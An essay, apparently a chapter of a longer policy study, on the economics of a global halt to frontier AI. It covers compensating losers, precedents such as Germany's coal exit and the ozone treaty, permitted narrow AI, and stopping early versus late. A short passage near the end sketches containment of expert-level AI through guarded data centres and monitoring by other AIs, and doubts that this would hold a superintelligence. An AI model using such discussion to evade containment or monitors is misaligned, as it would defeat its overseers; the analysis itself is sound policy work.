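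If governments relied on two-year extensions alone, a thirty-year halt would need 13 of them. With a 95% chance of success each time, the halt would have about a 51% chance of lasting that long. The drilling moratorium survived 26 renewals and failed at the next, a success rate of about 96%, which would give the halt a 61% chance. These figures treat every renewal as equally risky, but most of the moratorium's renewals were probably safe, and nearly all the risk came in the one year when petrol passed $4 a gallon.

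## Paying those who lose by a halt

Governments that want a halt to survive repeated votes could pay the people with the most reason to campaign against it. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed what is now called the compensation principle, which says that a policy makes a country better off if the winners could pay the losers in full and still come out ahead.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt makes 90 people safer, which is worth 10 to each of them, and costs each of another 10 people 50. The gains total 900 and the losses 500, so the halt passes the test. If each winner pays 6, each loser receives 54, and everybody ends up 4 better off. If the winners keep their money, each loser has five times as much at stake as any winner and a much stronger motive to organise. Kaldor thought that whether the winners should actually pay was a political question that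 economists had no special authority to answer. For a halt, payment also matters in practice, because losers who get nothing may be able to end it.

The 90 winners in this example gain safety, which they can't hand over, so they would have to pay the losers out of their ordinary income. Jones's estimates would justify large payments, but a voter who thinks the risk is close to zero would see those payments as just another tax.

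Four groups could ask for money:

- owners of stranded assets, meaning equipment and buildings that lose value because of the halt, such as chips bought for training
- workers who lose their jobs, from AI researchers to the electricians who wire data centres
- regions and countries that depend on the industry
- people who would have gained later, such as a patient whom a new drug would have cured in 2045, or the employees of a company that nobody founded

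A government could find the first three groups and estimate what they had lost. Nobody could draw up a list of the fourth.

### Germany's coal exit

When Germany decided in 2020 to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038, it offered money to all three groups it could identify.

| Recipient | Maximum sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coal regions | €40 billion | €14 billion for investment by the states, €26 billion for federal projects such as railways and research institutes |
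| RWE, in the west | €2.6 billion | Early closure of its lignite (brown coal) plants |
| LEAG, in the east | €1.75 billion | Early closure of its lignite plants |
| Older coal workers | About €5 billion | Income until they can draw a pension |

The two operators' shares add up to €4.35 billion, the total given in Enerdata's *EU Commission approves €1.75bn German plan to close lignite-fire power plants*. But LEAG may receive less than its maximum. According to Particle.news' *EU Clears Up to €1.75 Billion in German Aid to Leag*, about €1.2 billion is fixed and covers mine restoration and support for workers. The other €550 million depends on LEAG showing that its plants would have stayed profitable after their closing dates.

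Lignite mines and power stations employed only about 20,000 people in 2020, so the regional money alone comes to around €2 million per job. The government was trying to keep whole regions on its side, which costs far more than replacing wages.

The closures are on course. RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023) reported that the company had shut five power plant units since 2020. Clean Energy Wire expects western Germany to finish by 2030, eight years early, while LEAG will close its plants in stages between 2028 and 2038. It is less clear whether the compensation has won political support. The far-right AfD, which opposes the coal exit, came first in both of LEAG's home states, Saxony and Brandenburg, in the federal election of February 2025. Voters there had many other grievances, and nobody knows how they would have voted without the money.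 The evidence from Spain is more encouraging. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino found that the governing Socialists gained votes in coal-mining towns, relative to similar places, after agreeing a €250 million package with the unions in 2018.

### The Newfoundland cod closure

In July 1992 Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, where overfishing had almost wiped out the stock. About 30,000 people lost their work. When the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced that they would be offered C$225 a week, fishermen tried to break down the door of the room he was in. Within weeks the government raised the maximum payment to C$406 a week.

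Ministers expected the closure to last two years. When the cod didn't come back, they replaced the first programme in 1994 with a larger one, The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy. It also covered other closed fisheries and had a budget of C$1.9 billion over five years. Ministers had planned for about 26,500 people, but more than 40,000 qualified. Officials moved money out of retraining and licence buyouts to keep up the weekly payments, but the budget still ran out in August 1998, nine months early. The government then added about C$730 million.

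The money supported families, but much of it paid people to wait for a fishery that stayed closed. The province lost about a tenth of its population between 1992 and 2001. The government ended the moratorium only in 2024, after 32 years.

The ban lasted because there were so few cod left to catch that fishermen had little to gain from repeal, not because of the payments. An AI company under a halt would still have chips, data and a good idea of how to build the next model, so it would have more to gain from ending the halt.

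### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, told the United Nations that his country would leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries paid it to do so. He asked for $3.6 billion over 13 years, roughly half of what Ecuador expected to earn from drilling. The UN's development agency ran the fund for these payments. Donors would receive certificates that Ecuador promised to redeem if it ever extracted the oil.

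By August 2013 the fund held about $13 million, less than 0.4% of the target, and donors had pledged about $116 million more. Correa gave up the plan, and drilling began in 2016. Contributions were voluntary, so every rich country could hope that others would pay. Germany's development minister also objected to the precedent of paying a government not to do something. Correa had also made known his plan to drill if the money didn't arrive, so his offer looked a little like a threat.

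In a referendum in August 2023, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling in the area without the compensation that foreigners had been unwilling to pay. But most voters in Orellana, the province with the oilfields, wanted drilling to continue. The government missed the one-year deadline for closing the wells.

International compensation can work when the payments are compulsory. Since 1991, rich members of the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals have paid fixed shares into a fund, which has given poorer members more than $4 billion to switch to substitutes. But the fund pays for replacing equipment, not for growth that countries might have had, and cheap substitutes were available.

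### What a halt could afford to pay for

Stranded assets would be the easiest losses from an AI halt to compensate. Suppose governments had to compensate owners for $1 trillion of chips and buildings, about as much as the four largest cloud companies were expecting to invest in 2027 and about 3% of one year's American output. If Washington borrowed the whole sum at 3% interest and repaid it over thirty years, it would pay about $51 billion a year, less than 0.2% of output. The total would also be limited, because companies would stop buying equipment for training once the halt began.

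The MIRI draft would shrink this bill by letting owners keep their chips and run existing models on them. Its main text includes no payments to chip owners, although Scher and colleagues suggest that access to AI infrastructure could persuade reluctant countries to join. They concede that destroying the chips and factories would be safer in one respect, since a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Buying and scrapping the hardware would cost more at first, but it would remove most of the overhang and so reduce the gain from ending the halt later.

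Governments could also buy chips as they leave the factory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "compute reserve", in which public authorities acquire most or all of the leading chips and so control the pace of AI. Governments would then replace the chip makers' biggest customers. A cap on production would be cheaper for taxpayers, but the scarcity would raise the price of computing for everyone else and benefit owners of existing chips.

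There would be few enough researchers to pay them well. Paying 20,000 of them $1 million a year each for five years, a hypothetical and generous offer, would cost $100 billion. The United States, Russia, Japan and the European Union set a precedent in the 1990s, when they created the International Science and Technology Center to fund former Soviet weapons scientists. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists and found that roughly a fifth would consider working for a country such as North Korea or Iran, and that those with Western grants were less willing to.

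Taiwan would be far harder to compensate than any American county, because its exports depend so heavily on chips. The money would have to come from a coalition led by Washington and Beijing, and Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. A voluntary fund would also face the problem that defeated Ecuador's offer.

None of this compensates people for the forgone gains. In the IMF case, output without the halt is 5% larger after ten years and 16% larger after thirty. If output under the halt is 100 in year 30, people's claims come to 16, but the country never produced that 16 and has only the 100 to share out.

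A government could still compensate some people by taking from others. If a country has two equal halves, each with 50 under the halt and 58 without it, making up the first half's loss in full leaves the second half with 42. The second half's loss doubles from 8 to 16, and it now has the stronger grievance. If the government pays everybody equally, it has to tax them by the same amount, and they all end up where they started.

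Borrowing would only postpone the problem. If the government borrowed each year's shortfall at 3% interest, its debt would reach about 27% of annual output after ten years and about 240% after thirty. Lenders would have to cut their own spending to lend the money, since the extra output wouldn't exist anywhere under a global halt. They might also doubt that the country could repay them unless it lifted the halt, which would give them a reason to want it lifted.

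By comparison, Germany's whole coal package, including the payments to older workers, costs a little over 1% of one year's output, spread over almost two decades. Germany can afford this because the rest of its economy kept growing. A halt would forgo gains across the whole economy, so no untouched sector would remain to pay compensation for them.

A levy on computing could raise some of the money from existing AI. If existing AI added 3% to output after ten years and the levy captured a quarter of that, governments would collect about 0.7% of output a year. That would easily compensate chip owners, researchers and the worst-hit regions, but it would not cover an economy-wide shortfall.

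### Plan A's Citizen's Dividend

Plan A offers a payment far larger than any of these sums, which is possible because the plan doesn't stop AI from improving. Companies in the scenario must buy permits to use computing power and robots, and governments limit the number of permits. Demand exceeds the limit, so the price of a permit rises until it absorbs much of the profit from using AI workers. The American government pays out most of the fees to adults as a Citizen's Dividend.

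Accounts of the dividend's size differ. Astral Codex Ten describes it starting at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a huge fall in prices. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040, plus an average of $1,200 a year for each of about 4 billion adults in other countries. China is excluded because it would have its own AI boom.

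At $45,000 each, payments to roughly 270 million American adults would come to about $12 trillion a year, nearly 40% of what the country now produces. This is affordable only because the scenario's economy grows so fast. The AI Futures Project has world output growing roughly 200-fold in the 2030s, or about 70% a year. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) add that the permits limit growth to one doubling a year and that only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, so for most people the dividend replaces a wage.

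If growth followed the IMF's forecast instead, AI would add 5% to output after ten years, and the dividend would be much smaller. Even if the government captured half of that gain, each adult would receive just under $3,000 a year at today's output. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes several doubts about the faster path. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that AI would spread so quickly or that permit fees alone could fund such a large increase in welfare spending. In a model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, automating AI research need not transform the economy if it speeds up only a narrow set of abilities.

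Other proposals to share AI's wealth draw on the same source. Business Standard's *OpenAI urges grid, safety net spending to prepare for AI-driven changes* reports that OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a proposal by Bores, the New York politician who lost his primary in June, for direct payments to Americans that would begin if AI greatly raised productivity and concentrated wealth. Under a strict halt, these schemes would have little or nothing to pay out.

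Promised payments could even make a halt harder to defend. Voters might never notice that growth was half a point lower, but they would notice a candidate who promised them $45,000 a year if the halt ended. Even if the promise were wildly optimistic, it would turn a loss nobody could see into a specific sum for each voter.

### Promises that later governments could break

Chip owners and researchers would give up their position at the start of a halt, but their compensation might have to be paid for decades by governments that had never agreed to it. Even a willing government can be slow to pay. Germany signed its agreement with the lignite companies in 2021, but the deal could not take effect until November 2025, after the European Commission had cleared it and parliament had amended it, according to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into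 force* (2025). LEAG's law firm, Linklaters (2025), reports that the company signed the final terms on 11 December 2025, in time for a first instalment at the end of that year.

Payments that reach every voter can last longer. The research institute Epoch AI points out that nearly every developed country maintains large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the very poor, and argues that nothing inherent prevents these from continuing indefinitely. But even popular payments can be cut. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor halved the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the authority to do so. Payments to chip companies would have far fewer supporters than Alaska's dividend, and a politician could win votes by cancelling them.

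Paying everything on the first day would solve the companies' problem, but a company could then take the money and lobby for repeal, hoping to profit from the end of the halt as well. If it were paid in yearly instalments that stopped when the halt did, it would lose the remaining payments by winning repeal. Ecuador's certificates would have discouraged drilling in a similar way, by giving donors a claim on the country if it drilled. A halt agreement could require companies to return part of their compensation if training resumed within, say, ten years.

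### Inflated claims

A company that hopes for compensation has a strong incentive to exaggerate its losses, and it usually knows more about them than the government does. Germany settled on €2.6 billion for RWE, and the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation in March 2021. Modern Power Systems reports that in December 2022 Germany submitted a new way of calculating RWE's forgone profits to justify the sum. The total stayed the same under the new method, which suggests that the negotiators had agreed the price first. By then, however, RWE had also promised to leave coal by 2030 instead of 2038 for the same money.

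Forgone profits would be much harder to calculate for an AI company than for a lignite plant, which has years of accounts and sells a standard product. Windfall Trust cites an estimate that Anthropic would make its first profit only in the third quarter of 2026. A company's claim would therefore rest on forecasts, and published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of a hundred. Executives who had told investors that their next model would transform the economy could repeat that forecast to a compensation board. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* describes one safeguard, an approved formula that will determine LEAG's forgone profits.

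Promising compensation could also encourage companies to build more before the halt. Suppose a data centre costs 100, would be worth 120 without a halt and 20 with one, and the company puts the chance of a halt at 30%. The project is worth 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90 on average, so the company doesn't build it. If the government promises to refund the full cost, the average rises to 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 114, and the company goes ahead. If the halt then happens, taxpayers pay for a data centre that was built only because of the promise. Governments could avoid most of this by refunding only what companies had bought before a fixed date, less wear and tear.

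### Claims in court

Some owners could demand payment whether or not politicians offered it. The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. If federal agents seized a company's chips, the company would have a strong case for compensation. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed raisin growers for the part of their crop it had claimed.

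Restricting what owners may do with their property usually costs the government much less. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer's building had lost about three quarters of its value when the state banned alcohol, and the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing. A ban on large training runs that left the chips free for other work looks much like the Kansas law. Courts today also consider how much value the owner has lost and whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment. Inspections could raise a separate claim. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing physical access to chips, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that giving outsiders a right of access to private property can itself require compensation. The Court made an exception for many ordinary safety inspections.

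Companies would have a stronger claim to compensation if governments had encouraged their investments. Germany's constitutional court upheld most of the nuclear exit in 2016, but ruled that the operators deserved compensation for money they had spent because of the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes. A government that had urged companies to build data centres and then banned the training runs they were built for could face a similar claim.

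Foreign investors can often also take a government to international arbitration under a treaty. The Swedish company Vattenfall did so over the German nuclear exit, and received about €1.4 billion of the €2.4 billion settlement. In 2022 arbitrators ordered Italy to pay the British oil company Rockhopper €190 million plus interest after a ban on drilling near the coast stopped a project that had not yet produced any oil. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 on procedural grounds, so the case is of limited use as a precedent, but it shows that arbitrators may be willing to award compensation for profits a company has not yet earned.

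Governments can block such claims in advance. The Pacific trade agreement CPTPP lets its members do this for tobacco rules. A halt treaty could contain a similar clause for AI, though the prospect of losing the right to sue would give investors another reason to oppose the treaty before anyone signed it.

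## Whether permitted narrow AI would relieve the pressure

Compensation cannot cover a loss that runs through the whole economy, but governments could make the loss smaller by leaving people as much AI as they judged safe. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, companies and researchers could still:

- run models that existed before the halt, on monitored chips
- give those models further training of up to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model
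- train new models without permission below 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips would reach in about a week
- apply for exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that the coalition's technical body considers safe, even for runs above the 10^24 limit

The draft also encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, provided it doesn't advance general ability.

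The right to retrain old models would matter more each year as their training data went out of date. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). For a model with 400 billion parameters, 10^23 operations (FLOP) would cover about 42 billion tokens, roughly six times the text of English Wikipedia. That would keep an old model up to date on new laws and medicines. It might also make the model more capable, since much of developers' progress after 2024 came from further training of this kind. Scher and colleagues rely on a list of approved methods to prevent such gains in capability.

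Other clauses could make permitted AI scarce or expensive. Inspectors could have chips switched off if they couldn't verify how the owners used the chips. Scher and colleagues expect chips to need either constant on-site monitoring or a shutdown until better monitoring technology exists. Governments could also cap chip production at roughly the level needed to replace old chips, plus a modest expansion.

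The draft would also ban research into more efficient AI chips and into methods that sharply cut the computing needed for training. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that scientific output would probably keep growing for a while if AI capability stopped improving today, partly because the price of any given capability has fallen every year. *Is there "Secret Sauce'' in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where it makes existing capabilities cheaper. Engineers would go on cutting costs if AI reached a plateau, but the MIRI draft would make much of that work illegal.

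Cost already limits what people do with AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that scores on standard tests improve more slowly when spending on inference stays constant. During a halt, a firm could often get better answers from an old model by paying for more computing, but it would be competing for a capped supply of chips.

### What each sector would recover

The share of the forgone gain that permitted AI recovers is

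growth from permitted AI / growth from AI without a halt

In the earlier IMF example, existing AI supplied 0.3 of the 0.5 extra points of growth, or 60%. If frontier AI would have added 8 points, as in Amodei's low-end forecast, and existing AI adds half a point, the share is 6%. The same permitted tools could therefore make a halt tolerable or barely affect its cost. The effect also varies by sector, because some jobs need only a specialised system.

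Driving is the easiest case. By spring 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries. Waymo was judging its own product, but even a much smaller effect would save many lives if driverless cars became common, since nearly 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. Waymo has experimented with adapting Gemini, a general model from its sister company Google, to driving, so a halt would prevent some future improvements.

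In drug discovery, narrow AI has already changed the early stages of research. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, took about 11 days to train on hardware that could not have performed 10^22 operations in that time, so a laboratory could repeat the run without permission. In June 2025, researchers at MIT released Boltz-2, which estimates how tightly a possible drug binds to its target. They reported accuracy close to physics simulations that need about a thousand times as much computing. That month, the company Chai Discovery reported that about 16% of the antibodies its model designed bound to their targets, compared with well under 1% for earlier computational methods.

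These results concern the design of molecules, while most of the delay comes from testing them in people. Permitted narrow AI could provide much of the gain in molecular design. But if the main benefit of frontier AI would have been a better understanding of which diseases to attack and how, researchers would lose most of that benefit under a halt.

Office workers and programmers would keep today's general models, with their flaws. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an experiment in which 758 consultants did much better with a model on tasks it could handle, and worse on a task of similar difficulty that it couldn't. During a halt, the set of tasks that models can handle would stop growing. Firms would have time to learn which tasks those are, but models would remain unable to do the rest.

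Nobody has measured how much of the forgone gain each sector would keep. The shares below are rough judgements for the first ten years.

| Sector | What people would keep | What they would lose | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Specialised systems, under an exemption | Improvements borrowed from later general models | Three quarters or more |
| Drug discovery | Protein and molecule models, some under an exemption | General systems that could plan research | About half |
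| Office work and software | Models that existed at the start | Systems able to do whole jobs | Over half if later AI were only a better tool, under a tenth if it replaced workers |
| Care and construction | Robots for particular tasks | General-purpose robots | A quarter or less |

Care and construction are at the bottom of the table, but they matter because they are the slow-growing sectors that would hold back the whole economy under Baumol's growth disease. Narrow AI has done little for them so far.

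### The AI that firms have not yet adopted

Most of the relief in the early years would come from firms putting existing AI to use. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) cites a January 2026 index in which Anthropic found people using its Claude models for only 17.2% of the tasks in a US government database of occupations. The index leaves out other companies' models, and many of the tasks involve physical work, but it suggests plenty of room for growth.

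Suppose 20% of firms use AI well when a halt begins and the share rises by four percentage points a year. It would reach 80% after fifteen years. In a thirty-year halt, growth from wider adoption would run out about halfway through, and voters would then feel the full loss of what frontier AI could have added.

How much relief comes from slow adoption depends on why it is slow. If firms need time to reorganise their work and train staff, a halt gives them that time. Managers who expect a much better model in six months also have a reason to wait, and a halt might speed adoption by removing it. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that consumers' trust in AI is still low on average and that many businesses struggle to adopt it successfully. If the models are too unreliable for the work, only better models would solve the problem. The evidence doesn't settle why adoption is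 slow. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* describes conflicting results from studies of individual tasks, and little sign yet of higher productivity across whole economies.

The size of the forgone gain also depends on how far frontier AI would have improved without a halt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that computing for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million and projects that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If those investments didn't pay off, companies might cut spending, and progress would slow even without a halt. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that returns to extra computing diminish so strongly that developers with small budgets will eventually approach the performance of the best models.

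If Gundlach and colleagues are right, models trained below the computing limit could do most of what larger ones would have done, so a halt would cost little, but the limit would also do little to keep AI from becoming dangerous. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that frontier progress has come mainly from more computing, which would make the limit more effective but also more expensive.

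### Substitutes and the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for a ban that lasted because people had substitutes. Signed in 1987, it restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Rich countries first agreed to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

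Governments could tighten the rules on CFCs so quickly because substitutes appeared. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Customers could still refrigerate their food, and producers had new chemicals to sell, often at higher prices. Some substitutes also damaged the ozone layer, though less, and others were powerful greenhouse gases that governments later agreed to phase down.

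The treaty also allowed exemptions for essential uses, which had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and have no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main example. Americans could buy CFC inhalers containing albuterol, a common asthma drug, until the government stopped their sale at the end of 2008 because replacements were available. Because the new albuterol inhalers were under patent, the average cost to the patient rose from about $14 to $25. The increase hurt people who needed the drug, but it came two decades into the treaty and didn't threaten it.

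The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay for the switch away from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries another reason to join.

The MIRI draft has similar inducements. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips, and governments would normally refuse to sell chips to anyone else. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. A country that left the halt could then lose access to the AI it already relied on. This threat would work on most countries but have little effect on the United States or China, which have their own chips and models.

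A halt could also create demand for narrow AI, just as the ozone treaty created demand for new refrigerants. Many researchers and investors who could no longer work on or fund general models would probably turn to medicine, driving and robotics. If so, permitted AI would improve faster during a halt than it does now, though nobody has estimated how much faster.

The ozone treaty's substitutes did the same job as the chemicals they replaced, but permitted AI relieves the pressure only where people want a particular service that it can provide. A driverless car is a good substitute for a more general AI that can drive. However, a protein model can't replace an AI scientist, and a 2026 chatbot can't replace a system that could run a company's accounts unaided.

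An exemption would also be riskier for AI than it was for CFCs. Each tonne of CFC used in inhalers did a small, predictable amount of damage, so governments could decide mainly on whether patients needed it. Under the draft, officials would have to decide whether a training run was safe, and a single mistake might produce the system that the halt was meant to prevent.

### How permitted AI could keep the pressure alive

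A halt that allowed inference would leave the AI industry with both the money to lobby and the means to restart frontier training. Permitted uses and forbidden training runs both need chips, so a government that let the chip supply grow to make AI cheaper would also make a breakout faster.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* works out how large this effect could be under the AI Futures Project's plan, which slows software progress but lets computing grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing makes an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of self-improvement by AI) about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 than at the start, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. At that speed, an explosion that would have taken a year could take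 a day.

The MIRI draft's cap on chip production would reduce this danger. If the stock of chips grew by 5% a year, it would be 4.3 times as large after thirty years. By the same estimate, an intelligence explosion would then be about 2.8 times faster. But the cap would also leave hospitals, offices and laboratories with less computing in the decades when they would need it most.

A review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, *plan a by ai 2040*, argues that the risk from an intelligence explosion depends more on how much people know about alignment when it starts than on its speed, and predicts that this knowledge will grow during the slowdown. An overhang would then matter less, which favours letting people use plenty of computing during a halt, provided that safety research progresses.

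Permitted AI could also remind voters of what they were missing. When a ban removes a product from daily life, people gradually stop wanting it, as happened with whale meat in Japan. But people who used a chatbot every day would keep running into things it couldn't do. If it filled in most of a tax return and then made a mistake, its user could easily imagine a version that got everything right. In the DVD experiment, people thought more about an alternative when something brought it to mind, and chatbot users would be reminded several times a day.

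People may instead grow attached to the AI they have. The users who complained about losing GPT-4o wanted the old model back rather than a better one. No study has followed people who used the same AI for years while hearing that a stronger one was possible, so both predictions are guesses.

### A DNA model on the borderline

Defining narrow AI would be hardest in biology, where specialised models are already as large as some general ones. Under the MIRI draft, AlphaFold 2 would need no permission, but Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, took more than twice the draft's limit to train. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP at six operations per parameter per letter.

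Evo 2 has a narrow purpose and can't write an email or plan a project. It predicts which mutations are harmful, and its developers reported over 90% accuracy on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It can also propose new DNA. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University described using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses.

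Under the draft, the Arc Institute would need an exemption to train a same-sized successor to Evo 2. The technical body could grant one for medical technology, but the United States or China could veto it. Inspectors would also check that the developers used only approved methods. Evo 2 uses an unusual design that processes very long sequences faster than the standard one, and a general language model used an earlier version of it. Research into better designs for DNA models could therefore also improve chatbots, and might be illegal even if the DNA model were allowed.

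Other models start general and become specialised. In October 2025 Google and Yale University described a model made by training Gemma, a general language model with 27 billion parameters, on data about gene activity in cells. It predicted that a drug could make tumours easier for the immune system to detect, and laboratory tests on human cells supported the prediction. Under the draft, developers could adapt old models in this way, within the limit on further training. As those models aged, developers would have no newer general model to start from.

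To make misuse harder, the developers of the biology model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. A biology model could help someone design a dangerous germ even if it were nowhere near superintelligence. The draft restricts research that leads towards superintelligence, so officials would need other rules to deal with that risk.

These cases would give companies an incentive to describe general research as medical, and governments an incentive to believe them when the work was profitable. The review predicts that the boundary between legitimate and forbidden AI research will be fuzzy enough to cause much more conflict than the ban on human cloning does. The AI Futures Project imagines such a dispute in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job from small amounts of data. The method would have huge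 economic benefits but might also pose huge dangers. One critic objected that the scenario offers no way to settle such a disagreement except for the two countries to destroy each other's computing facilities.

### Stopping later, at a higher level

Governments could avoid some of these disputes by allowing more capable general AI and stopping later. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers," and Plan A would raise its ceiling to the level of top human experts.

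Existing AI alone could bring far smaller gains than Plan A. In Plan A, American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, which would make it about 61 times as large after seven years. *plan a by ai 2040* describes that rate as too high and gives a guess of 30 to 60%, which would still make output 6 to 27 times as large. With existing AI alone and growth of 3.3% a year, output would rise by 26% over the same period.

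Plan A's growth continues during the pause because expert-level AI can replace workers. Each new data centre then adds the equivalent of more workers to the economy, even if the AI in it never improves. Today's models mostly help existing workers, so the gain levels off once everyone has them. Most of the economic benefit could therefore depend on whether the halt comes just before or just after expert-level AI.

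Growth on that scale would also weaken the economic case for going further. With γ at 2, Jones's formula implies that a population already six times richer should accept an extinction risk of less than 1% for faster growth alone, instead of 4.9%. The medical argument would remain, unless expert-level AI had already delivered the cures. According to the review, a near-total shutdown would probably be less stable than Plan A because growth would be much slower.

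Plan A accepts more danger in exchange. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, so a ceiling that rises step by step could still go too high. Scott Alexander explains on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the plan's safety rests mainly on keeping expert-level AIs in guarded data centres. Their outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies would monitor everything they did. He says this would not contain a true superintelligence. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of controlling even the early systems.

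Monitoring would also be harder. With the models of 2025, inspectors mainly have to tell training from inference. Once a model can do AI research, inference is dangerous too, and inspectors would have to know what the model was working on. Scher and colleagues warn that verification might then become impossible. According to the review, however, more capable AI would also help governments enforce a slowdown, though there would be only a modest window between AI that is good enough to police a ban and AI that is already too dangerous.

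An early halt would probably be more likely than a late one to collapse under economic pressure, but a late halt would be more dangerous if it collapsed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an early halt has a 60% chance of collapsing and that a collapse leads to catastrophe 40% of the time, for a total risk of 24%. A late halt has a 30% chance of collapsing, but catastrophe follows 60% of the time, and reaching expert-level AI before the halt adds a 10% risk of catastrophe. The total is then about 26%, slightly worse than stopping early. If reaching expert-level AI adds only a 5% risk, the total falls to about 22% and stopping later is safer, even before counting the extra income and cures.
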